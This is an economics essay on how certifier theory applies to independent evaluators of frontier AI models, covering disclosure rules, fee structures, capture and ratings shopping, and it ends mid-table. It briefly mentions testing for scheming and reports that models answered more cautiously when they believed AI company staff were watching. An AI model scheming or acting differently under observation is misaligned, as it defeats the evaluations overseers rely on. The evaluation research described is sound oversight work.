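# What the economics of certifiers predicts about independent evaluators of frontier AI models

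## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and what economists mean by a certifier

A certifier is a third party that inspects something whose quality the seller knows better than the buyer, and reports on it. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, accounting firms for company accounts, and Underwriters Laboratories for electrical goods. A small group of organisations now does comparable work for artificial intelligence. They test the most capable AI models, or examine how the companies that build them manage risk, and report their findings. Economists have studied for decades when a certifier's report should be believed. They were studying older industries, but much of their work ought to apply to AI.

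*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer is the company that trains such a model, and an evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that assesses its models or its safety practices. Some evaluators are more independent of the developer than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes evaluation by developers themselves, by contractors, and by independent third parties.

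### Tests, reviews and audits

Most evaluators get access to a model, set it tasks and score what it does. METR measures how much computer work AI agents can handle, from proposing minor code changes to doing AI research without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge of it. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes simulations that test both how useful a model is to hackers and how well it withstands their attacks.

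SecureBio, which checks unreleased models for biological risk, describes its method in some detail. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training, since a determined user might get round those. It keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A mismatch may mean that the other tasks were in the model's training data.

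Reviewing a developer's own risk report is a different job. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and finds it odd that people so often conflate them, because the skills seem so different. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is analysis. So is most of the work described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Buck suspects that when AI is most dangerous, outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and developers will report the rest. If that's right, a reviewer can reason without error and still reach a wrong conclusion because the developer left something out.

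An audit of company practice examines how a developer guards its models against theft, how it uses unreleased models internally, and who decides that a model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They judged that no audit fully met this definition at the end of 2025. The case for such audits is that testing a finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and that some arise inside the developer long before release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI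 auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

Embedded evaluators try to get that access by working inside the developer, with some view of its internal models, data and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. This covers much more than a test of a finished model, but it still focuses mostly on how the models behave rather than how the company governs itself.

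These organisations differ in type. Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, because it doubted that a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its work. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank that is not exactly trying to be the auditor, although it plans some pilot audits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public agencies.

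| Evaluator | Legal form | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Tests of AI agents, incident investigations, reviews of developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Tests for scheming, embedded evaluation |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tests of model behaviour, incident investigations, reviews of developers' internal tests |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Pre-release tests of biological capabilities and safeguards |
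| Irregular | Investor-backed company | Simulated cyberattacks by and against models |
| UK AISI | Government body | Pre-release tests |
| US CAISI | Government body | Pre-release tests, evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| AVERI | Nonprofit think tank | Audit methods and standards, pilot audits |

The American agency's name may be changing, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses an acronym with an extra letter, apparently for the same body.

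### The market for lemons

The standard explanation of why markets need certifiers starts with George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, named after the American slang for a bad used car. Owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. At any other price, the average car on offer is likewise worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, and the market collapses. In this process, which economists call adverse selection, a price that reflects average quality drives out the better sellers,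 which lowers the average.

Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in frontier AI. A careless developer can spend less on safety than a careful one and still make similar claims, and a customer who can't tell them apart has no reason to pay the careful developer more.

Real buyers may do worse than the buyers in Akerlof's model, who judge average quality correctly. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. When participants knew nothing about the systems' quality, they used AI too little where lemons were rare and too much where lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, while still hiding a second measure of quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Because the researchers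 decided what to disclose, the experiment shows the value of reliable information but not whether sellers would volunteer it.

### Unraveling, and why it stops

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that sellers would disclose their quality voluntarily. Their argument, called unraveling, assumes that a seller knows its quality, can prove it for free, and can stay silent but can't lie.

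Suppose three developers have models worth 100, 40 and 10 to a fully informed customer. The customer can't tell which is which, so if no developer discloses anything, it will pay the average, 50, for any of them. The developer of the best model therefore publishes proof of its value and charges 100. The customer now knows that a silent developer's model is worth 40 or 10 and offers 25, so the developer of the model worth 40 publishes too. The customer can then infer that the remaining model is worth 10. The customer learns all three values without any law requiring disclosure, because each time a developer discloses, the one with the next best model has a reason to follow.

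This result depends on all of its assumptions. If proof instead costs 40, the best developer still pays for it, because the 60 it has left is more than it could get by staying silent. The middle developer would have nothing left after paying, so it stays silent, and the customer pays 25 for either of the two remaining models without knowing which it has bought. For an AI developer, the 40 would include staff time, delay and the risk of leaking secrets, as well as any fee.

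Sellers may also not know their own quality. Suppose there are nine developers, three at each quality level, and only one at each level has a test result. Customers can't tell which developers have one. The developer with the good result publishes it. The other eight models are worth 43.75 on average, so the developer with a result of 40 does better by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from the developers that never ran the test. The assumption that sellers know their own quality seems especially likely to fail in AI. Brundage and colleagues think that developers have a limited ability to understand the risks of what they build, and a developer can also choose not to commission a test. Even a test it does run may give a misleading result. Krywko reports a Transluce finding that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's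 employees, though the effect was small on average.

Customers may also fail to treat a developer's silence as a bad sign. If they keep paying 50 for any untested model, the developers whose models are worth 40 and 10 both profit by staying silent. Erlei and colleagues conclude from earlier research that unraveling is often incomplete in practice, with sellers choosing what to disclose, burying bad news, or making the information too complicated to use.

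An evaluator could try to pressure developers into disclosing by treating a refusal as bad news. Buck is torn about this. If an assessor fills gaps with its best guess, a developer doing worse than expected benefits from hiding it. If the assessor assumes the worst, outsiders can't take its ratings at face value, and insiders may dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. The theory depends on treating silence as bad news, but an assessor that does so can lose credibility with the people who know most.

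A developer's own statement that its model is safe proves very little, so a certifier's role is to make proof possible. But certificates can attract untrustworthy sellers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

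### How well the roles fit

The developer is the seller, the evaluator is the certifier, and the readers are governments, customers, insurers, investors and the public. The developer is also a reader. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that developers use biological test results when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by AISI and CAISI found problems that developers then fixed. Unlike a credit rating, an evaluation can therefore help even if nobody outside the company sees it.

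The fit is poor in four respects. The most obvious is that there are very few developers. METR lists five that it has worked with on pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In the simple models there are many sellers, so buyers know roughly how common bad products are, and a certifier can lose a client without much harm. Five companies are too few to give anyone a reliable base rate, and an evaluator that falls out with one of them loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate. Having so few developers might also help, since a government can easily notice that one of them has published nothing and ask why.

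Much of the harm also falls on people who buy nothing. If a model helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the victims may never have been the developer's customers. The buyer of a bad car, by contrast, suffers for it and would pay to avoid it. Price drives unraveling, but it may hardly respond to dangers that fall on others. It could even rise with the danger, because skill at finding software flaws makes a model more valuable to a security firm while putting everyone else at risk. For risks like these, the pressure to disclose probably has to come from governments, insurers or public opinion.

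Economists also usually assume that a certifier wants profit. METR and Transluce are nonprofits with public missions, AISI and CAISI are government bodies, and only some of the other evaluators resemble the firms in economists' models. But nonprofits have interests to protect too. An organisation that wants to prevent catastrophes may value its influence over developers, or its access to them, about as much as a business values its revenue. Buck says Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. Losing them would do much more harm to an evaluator that only tests unreleased models.

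The most important difference between AI evaluators and the certifiers economists describe is probably that the developer controls what the evaluator can inspect. A car buyer can take the car to any mechanic, and in the simplest economic models a certifier learns the true quality of whatever it tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most AI evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. Embedding evaluators within the developer helps to a point. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme looked much more restrictive. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The seller therefore has some influence over how accurate the certifier's findings can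 be, even before anyone decides whether to report them.

Economists who study certifiers mainly ask how much a certifier reveals of what it finds, who pays it, and how coarse its reports are. All three questions also apply to AI evaluators. What an evaluator reveals depends on its own policy and on what its agreement with the developer lets it publish. Its money can come from the developer, from donors or from the state, and a developer can also pay in kind, with free use of its models. The evaluator's report might be a full technical account, a pass or fail, or something in between, such as the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

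## Theory: what a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that knows exactly how good a product is can choose to publish the full result, a pass or fail, or only the fact that the seller was tested. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, worked out which option earns a profit-seeking certifier the most. A certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only as much as buyers need to trade, which is sometimes nothing.

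### Lizzeri's model

The model has one seller, two buyers and one certifier. Only the seller knows the quality of its product at the start. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, breaks the game into five steps:

1. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which is its fixed policy on which findings lead to which public statement. It can't change either one later.
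2. The seller decides whether to pay.
3. If the seller pays, the certifier learns the product's quality, at no cost to itself.
4. The buyers see the fee, the rule, whether the seller paid, and whatever the rule requires the certifier to publish.
5. The buyers bid against each other, which pushes the price up to what they expect the product to be worth.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, measured in money. Without a certifier, buyers would pay 1/2 for any product. Now suppose a certifier charges 1/2 and publishes only that the seller paid. Buyers expect every seller to pay, so they assume that a seller that doesn't has a quality of 0. A seller that pays the fee sells its product for 1/2 and keeps nothing, and a seller that refuses also gets nothing. Refusing is therefore no better than paying, and if the certifier lowered its fee slightly, every seller would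 strictly prefer to pay. The certifier collects everything the products are worth, buyers learn nothing about quality, and every seller is worse off than if the certifier didn't exist.

Full disclosure is much less profitable. If the certifier charges a fee P and publishes the exact quality, only sellers above some cutoff x will pay. Buyers value the products below the cutoff at x/2 on average. The seller exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between x − P and x/2, so x = 2P. A share 1 − 2P of sellers therefore pays, and the certifier earns P(1 − 2P). It earns the most at a fee of 1/4, where it makes 1/8, a quarter of what it earns by revealing nothing. Full disclosure earns less because sellers gain different amounts from it. A seller with a quality of 0.1 will never pay more than 0.1 to reveal it, so a single fee has to either lose the weak sellers or undercharge the strong ones. If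 the certificate reveals nothing, all sellers gain the same amount from it, so the certifier can take the whole gain from each of them with one fee.

The answer changes if some products do more harm than good. Let quality run from −1 to 1, so that buyers are better off without half of the products. The average is now 0, and without a certifier buyers pay nothing even for the good ones. A certificate that every seller could get would also be worth 0. The certifier's best rule is a pass mark at 0. Passing products are worth 1/2 on average, so the certifier can charge 1/2 for a certificate. Half of the sellers qualify and all of them pay, so it earns 1/4, which is again the entire surplus. A pass mark of 0.2 would shut out some good products, and one of −0.2 would let in harmful ones and lower the price of a certificate. Either would earn the certifier 0.24.

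| Range of quality | What the certifier publishes | Best fee | Sellers who pay | Average earnings per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Nothing | 1/2 | All | 1/2 |
| 0 to 1 | Exact quality | 1/4 | Top half | 1/8 |
| −1 to 1 | Nothing | None possible | None | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | Exact quality | 1/2 | Top quarter | 1/8 |
| −1 to 1 | Pass or fail, with the mark at 0 | 1/2 | Top half | 1/4 |

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, quote Lizzeri's summary that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior". The example with harmful products seems closer to frontier AI, since presumably nobody should release some models. In that example certification does a lot of good, because there would be no market without it. But a buyer can't tell a model that barely passed from an excellent one. The pass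 mark is also set at the quality below which buyers wouldn't want the product. If much of the harm falls on people who don't buy the product, a pass mark that suits buyers will be too low for them.

The result for the range from 0 to 1 is fragile, because an uninformative certificate has value only as long as buyers believe that respectable sellers have it. Buyers could just as well expect nobody to pay for one. An uncertified product would then be worth 1/2, the certificate would add nothing to that, and no seller would buy it.

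### Rival certifiers, and fees that depend on the result

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose rivals have driven the fee for an uninformative certificate down to zero, so every seller has one and receives 1/2. Another certifier then offers to publish exact quality for a fee of 0.1. Sellers with quality above 0.6 switch, because they will keep more than 1/2. The remaining sellers are worth only 0.3 on average, so those above 0.4 switch too. This continues until only sellers below 0.2 still have the uninformative certificate. As competition pushes down the fee for full disclosure, this group shrinks towards zero. This is the unraveling argument again, except that the best sellers need a certifier willing to reveal their quality, which a monopolist has no reason to do. This assumes that certifiers report honestly. If sellers can shop for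 a lenient certifier, competition may make reports worse.

Competition between sellers may reduce the demand for accurate tests. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, point out that if an accurate test shows two products to be equally good, the sellers can compete only on price and their profits vanish. Random errors in the test make similar products look different. In theory this helps sellers only if buyers are loss-averse, meaning that they especially dislike getting less than they expected. But in laboratory markets, sellers earned more with noisy certification than with accurate certification. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100. If the leading developers' models are about equally safe, the developers may have little desire for precise measurements of the differences.

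A monopolist's silence also depends on its charging everyone the same fee. Pollrich and Strausz show that if the fee can vary with the result, the certifier can reveal everything and earn just as much. In the example with quality from 0 to 1, it would publish each seller's exact quality and charge a fee equal to that quality, again earning 1/2 on average. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators blamed inflated ratings on fees that rose with the rating, and reformers proposed flat fees paid in advance. Pollrich and Strausz show that a profit-maximising certifier restricted to flat fees will publish coarser reports. But they leave dishonest ratings out of their model, so they can't say whether flat fees are better on balance.

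### When quality depends on effort

In Lizzeri's model the product's quality is fixed before the certifier arrives, but an AI developer can decide how much to spend on safety. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997 working paper, published 2001) lets the seller choose its quality. Without a certifier, sellers have no reason to spend money on quality that buyers can't see. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (McClure, 2015), a set of lecture slides on the published version, notes that quality and price then both fall to zero. A certifier that revealed nothing would leave them at zero and have nothing to charge for, so even a monopoly certifier has to reveal something about quality.

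Certification still isn't fully informative, at least with a flat fee. McClure describes a rule under which the certifier publishes a product's true quality only some of the time, more often for better products, and otherwise publishes nothing useful. The certifier could earn the same by disclosing everything and charging more for higher quality. Under either scheme, a seller keeps only part of the price increase from improving its product, so it improves the product less than it would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

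A simple example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that making a product of quality q costs a seller q²/2t, where t is the seller's efficiency, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If buyers could see quality, each seller would choose q = t. Under the monopolist's best scheme, the condition in McClure's slides gives q = t². A seller with an efficiency of 0.5 then makes a product of quality 0.25 instead of 0.5, and average quality falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is still much better than having no certifier, since the market keeps five sixths of the gains it would have if buyers could see quality. For safety, though, the drop in quality might matter more than the lost profit.

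### When buyers dislike risk or can judge for themselves

Lizzeri's buyers will pay a product's average value even when they are unsure of its quality. More cautious buyers might offer only 0.4 for a product that is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, although its average value is 0.5. A certifier that removes the uncertainty creates 0.1 of value and can charge for it. In *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, Quesada and Peyrache find that with such buyers a monopoly certifier offers a menu of contracts, fully reveals quality above a threshold, and announces nothing about sellers below it. Governments and insurers worried about rare disasters are probably closer to these buyers than to Lizzeri's.

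Readers may also have evidence of their own. Guerra models buyers who have rough private estimates of quality and finds that a monopolist certifier then publishes ordered grades, like hotel stars. Customers can try an AI model once it is on sale, so they can form similar estimates of its usefulness. They will find it much harder to estimate whether it would help someone make a weapon, so Guerra's result is probably a better guide to reports on usefulness than to reports on danger.

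### When sellers don't know their own quality

In Lizzeri's model, the seller knows its quality perfectly, which is a strong assumption for AI. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing from an uninformed seller. Buyers would learn nothing from seeing such a seller decline the test, because the seller would know no more than they did.

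Haghpanah and colleagues then show that the certifier can make money again if buyers can't see whether a seller took the test and the seller can hide the result. In their example, a product is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the certifier offers the test for free but charges for the right to publish the score. Because the test is free and might bring good news, buyers assume that a seller who publishes no score took it and did badly. They would pay that seller nothing, so sellers with good scores pay the fee. With an exact test, the certifier can safely charge just under 1/2, which earns it about 1/4 per seller because half of the sellers have good scores. At a higher fee, there is also an outcome in which nobody publishes and buyers pay 1/2 for a product without a score.

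The certifier can earn more by making the test less precise. Suppose it adds a middle score and gives it to one bad product in nine and one good product in three. A product with that score is worth 3/4 on average, so its seller will also pay to publish, and the certifier's revenue rises to about 0.28. The most profitable test has a continuous range of scores and brings in about 0.32. An evaluator that sells the right to publish may therefore want a noisy test, though one far from pure noise, even if a precise test costs no more.

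Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, also study sellers that start out uninformed and can hide a result, but they add two realistic features. Testing is costly for the certifier, and a better product costs more to make or is worth more to the seller if unsold. They find that the certifier is willing to sell a precise test, but at a price that only some sellers will pay, so some results never reach buyers.

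Suppose that quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a product is worth half as much to its seller as to a buyer. If the certifier sells an exact test, its best fee is 9/32, and eight sellers in nine buy it. Sellers with results below 1/4 don't disclose them, so buyers can't tell them from untested sellers and pay 1/4 for any product without a certificate. Now suppose a regulator requires the certifier to give every quality below 1/2 the same bottom grade, while still reporting exact quality above that. The certifier's best fee falls to 1/4, every seller buys the test, and nobody gains by hiding the result, since buyers pay 1/4 even for the bottom grade. Buyers learn more from the coarser test. The certifier earns the same revenue in both cases, and prefers the exact test only because testing fewer sellers costs less.

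Asseyer and Weksler suggest this may help explain why only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, while the Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Credit ratings use scales of around 20 steps, whereas Energy Star has three possible outcomes. The comparison fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, because bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

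### When the seller can influence the test

The developer often has some say over what an evaluator tests. Asseyer and Weksler summarise two models from 2019 in which the seller picks the test itself. In one, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, the seller chooses in secret and may not get a result. It chooses the test that minimises what buyers will pay for a product with no published result. The seller might prefer to commit to a test that made buyers less suspicious of a missing result, but buyers couldn't see that it had done so. In the other, by Shishkin, the seller chooses openly but rarely gets usable evidence, and it prefers a simple pass mark. So an evaluator's report could be coarse because the developer asked for that, rather than because it serves the evaluator's own interests.

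In Chopra's *Employer Competition and Certification*, a sole certifier offers a menu of tests to job applicants who have only a rough idea of their own ability. Employers won't hire anyone without evidence, so the tests have to be informative. But the certifier gains by steering some applicants towards tests that satisfy only the less selective employer, and the more selective employer may respond by lowering its standard. If AI evaluators sold menus like this, a strict insurer or government agency might find too few developers with the evidence it wanted and accept weaker evidence.

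Evaluators that review a developer's own risk report are in a different position. Corrao asks what a certifier can achieve if it relies only on what the seller willingly reports. In most of the other models here, the certifier learns something the seller can't control.

### Can an AI evaluator commit, and can anyone see a refusal?

Lizzeri's certifier has to stick to its disclosure rule after it has seen the result. An AI evaluator can do this only if it controls what it publishes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a standard called AEF-1, which requires that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. An evaluator that met this standard would come close to Lizzeri's certifier, but it has to get these conditions from developers. In the twelve African evaluation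 projects the paper also examines, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the resources needed to run it were never more than partly independent. Those projects were mostly about how well AI works for African languages and users, not about unreleased frontier models, but access to unreleased models is even scarcer.

Even an evaluator with full control would struggle to write a complete disclosure rule in advance, because it may find a kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to look for and then have to decide what to publish. Full disclosure may not be acceptable either, because a complete account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. So some of what looks like strategic silence is likely to be caution, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart.

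The public can sometimes see when a developer refuses an evaluation. In September 2026, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, covered the decision the same day. The public noticed because the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models. If a developer quietly turns down a private evaluator that has never tested its models, probably nobody else will know.

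Readers need to know why a developer refused, as well as that it did. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined for a second time. But the American government had asked for its own review to come first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The government reversed its position in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. While the request stood, a developer with an excellent model had as much reason to refuse as one with a dangerous model. Stahl and Strausz (2017) make the related point that when sellers initiate certification, its absence suggests that they have something to hide, but when buyers initiate it, its absence reveals nothing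 about quality.

Lizzeri's result is much weaker when a product may lack a certificate for innocent reasons. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, suppose that one seller in ten can't submit for reasons unrelated to quality, while the other nine all do. Products without a certificate are then average, and buyers will pay 1/2 for them, so none of the nine has a reason to buy a certificate that reveals nothing. To earn a fee, the certifier has to offer a test that separates good products from bad ones.

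The industry's own language also makes refusals look more innocent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, says its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". Readers who accept that have little reason to be suspicious of a model that no outsider has tested.

### Predictions for AI evaluators

The theory predicts that an evaluator that dominates the market and is funded by flat fees from developers will publish little beyond whether a model meets a minimum standard. A detailed public report from such an evaluator would count against the theory, unless its readers were unusually cautious or refused to rely on anything less. The prediction doesn't cover evaluators funded by grants or taxes, since they have no fees to maximise. The theory also predicts that if reports contain little detail, developers will spend less on safety than they would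 if readers could see the results.

The theory predicts that reports will become more detailed as developers get more evaluators to choose from. The developers with the safest models will be the first to seek out an evaluator that publishes more, and the others will follow reluctantly. If the developers switching evaluators are those with weak results, they are more likely to be looking for a lenient one.

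The theory predicts that developers will submit even to tests that reveal almost nothing, if readers notice refusals and hold them against the developer. A long list of participating developers is therefore poor evidence that a test is demanding. Where developers have respectable reasons to refuse, or can refuse without anyone noticing, they should stop paying for tests that reveal little, and an evaluator that depends on their fees will have to offer results that could change readers' decisions.

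## Theory: how the source of payment affects rigor

The certifier in Lizzeri's model may reveal very little, but whatever it publishes is true. Real certifiers sometimes give a bad product a good report in return for money, repeat business or some other benefit. Economists call this capture. Whether certifiers resist it depends largely on how they earn their income and what they would lose if readers found out.

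### One favour against all future business

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) shows when a certifier's concern for its reputation will keep it honest. In the model, a new producer arrives each period with one product, whose quality lies between 0 and 1 and is known only to the producer. The producer can pay the usual fee for an honest inspection. But before inspecting the product, the certifier can offer to sell the producer a certificate for the top quality of 1. Buyers can't see this deal, but they discover the product's true quality once they use it. If the certificate was false, they never trust that certifier again.

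The certifier therefore compares one bribe with all of its future honest profits. If inspections cost nothing, a fee of 1/4 earns it an average of 1/8 per period, as in Lizzeri's full-disclosure example. A producer that doesn't pay the fee sells its product uncertified for 1/4, so it would gain 3/4 from a false top certificate and would pay up to that much for one. That bribe equals six periods of honest profit, so the certifier stays honest only if it values its future business at least that much. A low fee makes honesty harder to sustain. If the fee is only 0.1, the largest bribe is 0.9 and the average honest profit is 0.08, so the bribe equals more than eleven periods of profit.

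Strausz even finds that the safest fee is higher than the one a monopolist would choose. When the fee rises, more decent products go uncertified, so uncertified products sell for more and a false certificate raises a product's price by less. In this example, though, the best possible fee only reduces the six periods to about 5.8.

Bribes often take a less efficient form than cash, and the model allows for this. If only a third of a bribe's value reaches the certifier, the six periods fall to two. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, was allegedly rewarded with other lucrative work. A developer that wanted to reward an AI evaluator would probably do it indirectly too, perhaps with early access to its next AI model. But access matters so much to evaluators that this might work nearly as well as cash.

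Precise reports also make bribery more attractive. Pollrich and Wagner (*Informational opacity and honest certification*, 2013) argue that a certifier can reduce the risk of capture by revealing less, because this limits the bribes that sellers can offer. For example, a false pass gains a seller only the average value of the products that pass, so the seller can offer less for it than for a false top score.

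### Why a large certifier has more to lose

If two certifiers split the market at a fee of 1/4, each earns half as much per period, but a bribe is still worth 3/4, which now equals twelve periods of honest profit instead of six. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition will leave one certifier charging the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it.

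This is a simplified illustration, not Strausz's own model. An evaluator has N clients that all pay the same amount. One of them wants a favourable report and will leave if it doesn't get one. If the evaluator agrees, the favour comes to light with probability q, and all N clients then leave. The evaluator loses one client by refusing and an average of qN clients by agreeing, so refusing is better only if qN is greater than 1. If q is 0.2, an evaluator with four clients would lose an average of 0.8 of a client by agreeing, so it does better to agree. With ten clients it would lose an average of two, so it does better to refuse. The break-even point is five clients, which happens to be the number of developers on METR's list of partners for its pilot risk assessments.

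When clients differ in size, the evaluator should compare q, the chance of exposure, with the client's share of its income. A developer that provides 40% of the income can get its way unless q is at least 40%. In this model, donations give the evaluator more reason to be honest only if a scandal would end them, in which case they work like extra clients. A guaranteed grant doesn't change the calculation, although in practice it would help an evaluator survive the loss of a client.

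For AI evaluators, q is hard to estimate and probably varies a lot. In Strausz's model, buyers always learn the truth about a product soon after buying it. Anyone can check whether a released model's safeguards block dangerous requests, so a false report on that could be exposed within days, but a false report on how a developer uses its models internally might never be.

The same logic explains why producers don't vouch for themselves. A producer that lies risks only its own future sales, while a certifier that lies risks the fees of every producer it serves and can collect only one bribe before buyers find out. If inspections cost nothing and bribes are paid in cash, Strausz's formulas imply that a certifier can stay honest in some markets where producers can't, provided there are at least three producers. Frontier AI meets this condition, though not by a wide margin.

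The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required American accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz argues that the act reduced what an honest auditor could expect to earn, and so may have made capture more tempting. But consulting contracts are also a convenient way to pay a bribe. In his model, separating auditing from consulting helps if it reduces the value of bribes by a larger proportion than it reduces honest profits. The same test would apply to an AI evaluator that sells safety advice to the developers it assesses.

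### Fees that depend on publication

A certifier can face much the same temptation without a secret deal. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro note in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) that a company issuing a bond typically paid a rating agency only if the agency published its rating. An issuer that disliked the proposed rating could refuse to buy it and go to another agency. This is a contingent fee, because the agency's income depends on whether the client likes the result.

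In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency can test which it is, but only imperfectly. The agency announces its fee, prepares a report and shows it to the issuer, which then decides whether to buy it. Some investors understand the agency's incentives and allow for them. Others take ratings at face value, perhaps because their pay barely depends on how their investments perform. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency loses reputation.

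The agency inflates a rating when the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of default, and a default after a good rating costs the agency 50. Giving a good rating after a bad result then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.2 × 50, or 9, so a fee of 10 would make it worthwhile. If the chance of default were 30%, the expected cost would be 13.5 and the agency would report honestly. Ratings are therefore most likely to be too generous in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. The agency is also more likely to inflate ratings for large or frequent issuers.

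Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies are often worse than one. A second agency should give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. When they extend the model to two periods, so that an agency that loses its reputation also loses later business, one agency is always better. A monopolist can still be untrustworthy, as in a model they cite by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, where the agency builds a reputation with accurate ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones.

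Bolton and colleagues' main remedy is to make issuers pay before they see the rating, as the three largest agencies agreed to do in a settlement with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. This removes the reward for inflating a rating, but an issuer can still withhold a rating it dislikes, so they also want agencies to disclose every rating they produce. They add that somebody may need to check the agencies' methods, because an agency that has already received its fee has less reason to invest in accuracy. Upfront payment may also make reports less detailed, as Pollrich and Strausz found with flat fees. For safety claims, that loss of detail seems acceptable, because a detailed report is of little use if it is inflated.

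### Shopping when every rater is honest

Published ratings can be biased even if no agency inflates its ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers that see several unbiased ratings but disclose only the best. This practice, called ratings shopping, creates bias because the issuer picks the rating with the most favourable error.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of two unbiased scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the highest of five is 1.16 too high. The table converts these biases into points on a 100-point scale, for a product on which raters nearly agree and one on which they often disagree.

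| Scores obtained | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations | Points too high if the standard deviation is 2 | Points too high if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
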